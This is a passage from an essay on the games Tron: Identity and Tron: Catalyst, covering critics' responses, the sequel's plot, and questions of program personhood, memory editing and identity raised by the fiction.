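Two reviewers were moved by the game's decisions. In ComicBook.com's *Tron: Identity Review*, a critic with little experience of the franchise writes that seeing programs cut down because of a choice "really does feel impactful". Sorrel Kerr-Jung, a student columnist, says in The Post's *Sorrel's Side Quests* that every decision feels "sincerely weighty" and that the characters seem to have lived on the Grid all their lives, with religious views shaped by their world. But Kerr-Jung thinks the *Tron* films rest on "a comically limited understanding of artificial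 intelligence". A player can evidently care what happens to Grish or Cass while thinking the premise is nonsense as an account of software.

Other reviewers felt little connection to the characters. Matt Miller of Game Informer liked watching them think about fate and extinction, but called himself "a User who couldn't manage to marshal a lot of interest in these Programs". Aaron Riccio of Slant Magazine found "no weight to the derezzing or freeing of the various suspects" and no emotional connection between them and their world. Rick Lane of the Guardian praised the atmosphere and the flexible story, but thought that without the *Tron* licence the game would be "a fleeting and unremarkable visual novel".

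These are serious criticisms of the game, but they are not objections to the idea that a program could be a person. Matt Miller's main complaint is that he never felt like a detective, because the clues came to him too easily. Munro found the characters hard to keep hold of because the story moves so fast. Either criticism could apply to a short mystery about humans, and a player can find a character boring without doubting that the character is a person.

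Lane's criticism is a little different because it suggests that players may be responding to a familiar brand rather than to the characters. The other reviews don't fit that explanation very well. Matt Miller, a *Tron* fan, was unmoved, while the ComicBook.com reviewer barely knew *Tron* but was affected by the deaths. They gave the game equivalent scores, 7 out of 10 and 3.5 out of 5, so Metacritic averages can't show how many critics cared about the programs.

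We also can't tell from the reviews whether the game changed anyone's mind about real software. Critics write to help readers decide whether to buy a game, and these critics do not record what they thought about machine minds before and after playing. To measure an effect, a researcher would have to ask players, before and after, whether it is wrong to edit or delete a program that says it is afraid, and compare their answers with those of people who had played something else. Bithell told ComingSoon that he was pleasantly surprised by how much the audience "resonated with our characters" and wanted to know who lived on the Arq Grid. That is believable, but he was promoting a sequel at the time, and players can like a character without revising a moral opinion. There appears to be no discussion of *Tron: Identity* in scholarship or AI ethics, and no evidence that it has influenced either.

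### The sequel

*Tron: Catalyst*, released on 17 June 2025, is an action game with fights and light cycle chases. Its heroine is Exo, a courier in the Arq Grid's capital city. According to Tron Wiki's *Exo*, one of her packages contains a fragment of the glitch catalyst. The package explodes, and from then on, whenever Exo dies or chooses to set off the catalyst, the Grid goes back to an earlier time and only she remembers what happened. Core captures her and makes her fight in its arena. She escapes, and a guard named Conn hunts her through the rest of the story.

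Bithell's interviews around the release mostly cover the game's design and its place in the franchise, but one answer deals with how ISOs would live. He told Madsen that he enjoyed thinking about how digital culture differs from human culture, such as what programs trade, what their families and romances look like, and whether they still believe in the Users. In *What Would Flynn Do?*, an article for Microsoft's Xbox Wire site, he asked what "a society of AI programs left to their own devices" would become after thousands of cycles, and what it would think of us.

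He also wanted to see how the characters from the first game had changed. Query has done badly. The publisher, Big Fan Games, writes on its page for *Catalyst*, "First Core tore down the Repository, then they tore down Query." He has lost his credentials and his hope, and Exo finds him in a bar. His order never accepted what he learned about the end of the Grid, because only Cass could confirm it as a witness. According to Tron Wiki, Core keeps recapturing Cass, who is in a cell again.

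The codex in *Catalyst* is vaguer about the Repository, attributing its demolition to "mysterious circumstances", which is probably what the public knows. Core had a motive, since it fears information and the building had just been the scene of an embarrassing investigation.

Tron Wiki reports that Sierra escapes from the Repository whatever the player decided, and that the Automata later elect him as their leader. He commissions an embassy on the Repository's former site, hoping to make his people seem less strange to their neighbours.

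### What happened to the player's choices

Judging by the sequel, most of the player's choices in *Identity* don't matter, although Query promises at the end of the game that they will. Whatever the player chose, Sierra gets out and Cass ends up in Core's hands, and Cass sends word that Query shouldn't worry. Exo reports that Cass holds no grudge against Query over the imprisonment, even if Query let Grish take Cass back to the vault instead of trying to stop it.

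The studio had a practical reason to bypass the choices. In AppTrigger's *Mike Bithell Talks About His Latest Game, Tron* (2025), Bithell says that the studio built the story "with new players in mind" and gives them whatever background they need. Players who had never met Sierra could hardly say whether they had let him out of the Library. The studio would also have had to write and test different versions of every scene with a returning character, in a game where the player can already restart time at awkward moments.

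Sierra's escape makes the decision about him less consequential, but it doesn't excuse a player who left him locked up without knowing he would get out.

The sequel does more to undermine Sierra's promise to remember who freed him, because players who made opposite choices meet the same Sierra two years later, standing beside Query among Exo's allies in the last scene. One detail may even favour one of those choices. Query gives Exo code that lets her create a decoy, and mentions that he got it from a man in the Repository's library. If that man is Sierra, the two parted on good enough terms to trade code, which would be odd if Query had left him there.

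The sequel conflicts less with the player's life-and-death choices. Grish, Ada, Prinz and Proxy can all die in *Identity*, and none of them has a part in Tron Wiki's account of Exo's adventure. A player who killed Proxy can still think of her as dead, and one who saved Ada can assume that she found another library. Cass may be an exception, because one player reported an ending of *Identity* in which Cass dies. If that report is right, the sequel contradicts that ending.

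### Death and memory in the time loops

Death means less in *Catalyst* because it can be undone. At the docks outside the city, Conn kills Sierra and Spectre, the leader of a resistance group called Reset, and then kills Exo. The Grid then goes back in time, and all three are alive again. In Xbox Wire, Bithell compares this power to permanently having "god mode", a cheat setting that makes a player invulnerable. He told Madsen that the loops also suited a story about characters who break "the oppressive loops of their society".

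The loops raise a problem about memory at least as large as anything in *Identity*. The Grid is a world inside a computer, and its loops sound more like an administrator restoring a server from a backup than like time running backwards. Tron Wiki describes the Grid as reverting to "an earlier timestamp", and Big Fan Games writes of "system level time loops". If time really ran backwards, the cancelled events would never have happened and nobody would have lost anything. But if the Grid is restored from a backup, every program has lived through hours that are now missing from its memory, and Exo can do this to them whenever she likes. For Sierra, this is much better than staying dead, but a program that had just fallen in love might object to losing those hours.

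Exo's friends forget her after each loop, so she has to introduce herself again to people who have already risked their lives for her. Her ally Oracle, a researcher, can make chosen outcomes survive a reset, and uses this ability to keep Cass free. Exo then has to tell Query that Cass is safe, because he has forgotten asking Exo to arrange it.

### Edited discs and composite soldiers

In *Catalyst*, Query alters memories as well as restoring them. Exo can't leave the city without passing a checkpoint where Core scans each traveller's disc, which amounts to a routine search of people's memories. Query offers to edit her disc to hide her crimes from the scanner if she first checks on a friend he is worried about. She does, and he edits the disc. Tron Wiki describes the edit as erasing the memories in one place and suppressing them in another. The difference would matter to Exo because she might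 recover a suppressed memory.

Exo knows what Query will change and why, so her consent is clearer than Grish's was. The edit is still striking for a former Disciple of Tron, because he is tampering with evidence. Query can reasonably answer that Core has no right to the evidence, because its guards would use it to recapture a courier whose only offence at the start was carrying the wrong package.

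Kiya, a guide at the Automata embassy, makes a smaller change to Exo's disc. In return for access codes that Exo has stolen from Core, Kiya edits the disc so that Exo can enter the top floor, but leaves her memories and character alone. The ambassador upstairs, Spart, has agreed to hand Exo over to Conn in exchange for the Automata's safety. Kiya may not have known about the deal, and Exo didn't know about it when she agreed to the edit. Exo is more careful later, when an Automata sage named Tan orders her to give him her disc. She refuses and kills him in the fight that follows.

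Tacitus, a Core scientist and Conn's superior, imprisons programs and experiments on them without their consent to develop stronger soldiers. His fortress has an Induction Chamber, which extracts and converts their code. According to Tron Wiki, one guard there asks another what happens to the extracted code, and the other says it isn't their place to ask. In the basement, a program named Moto repairs the victims. Moto has the same face as Tacitus and calls him a brother.

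The results are composite soldiers, which Core assembles from the code of many programs. One of them, Enzer, is a guard in the fortress, and Exo kills him. It is hard to say who Enzer was, because he has no single original to restore, whereas Tron still existed beneath Rinzler and could come back. If Enzer inherited some memories along with the code, the followers of Locke who think overlapping memories are enough to make one person would have to say that he is the same person as each of several prisoners, who were plainly different people. It seems more sensible to treat him as someone new, made from parts that Core had no right to take. That also makes his death more troubling, because he didn't choose to be built and had no earlier life to return to.

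Exo disables the chamber by stealing Automata code that it can't convert and stepping inside with the code running through her circuits. Oracle then makes the damage permanent across loops. But Exo takes code from people too. Partway through the story, she learns to strip it from her enemies and use it for a while to change her own attacks, which gives the player a combat bonus. She has a better excuse than Tacitus, since her enemies are trying to kill her and she isn't building anyone out of their code, but none of them has agreed to it.
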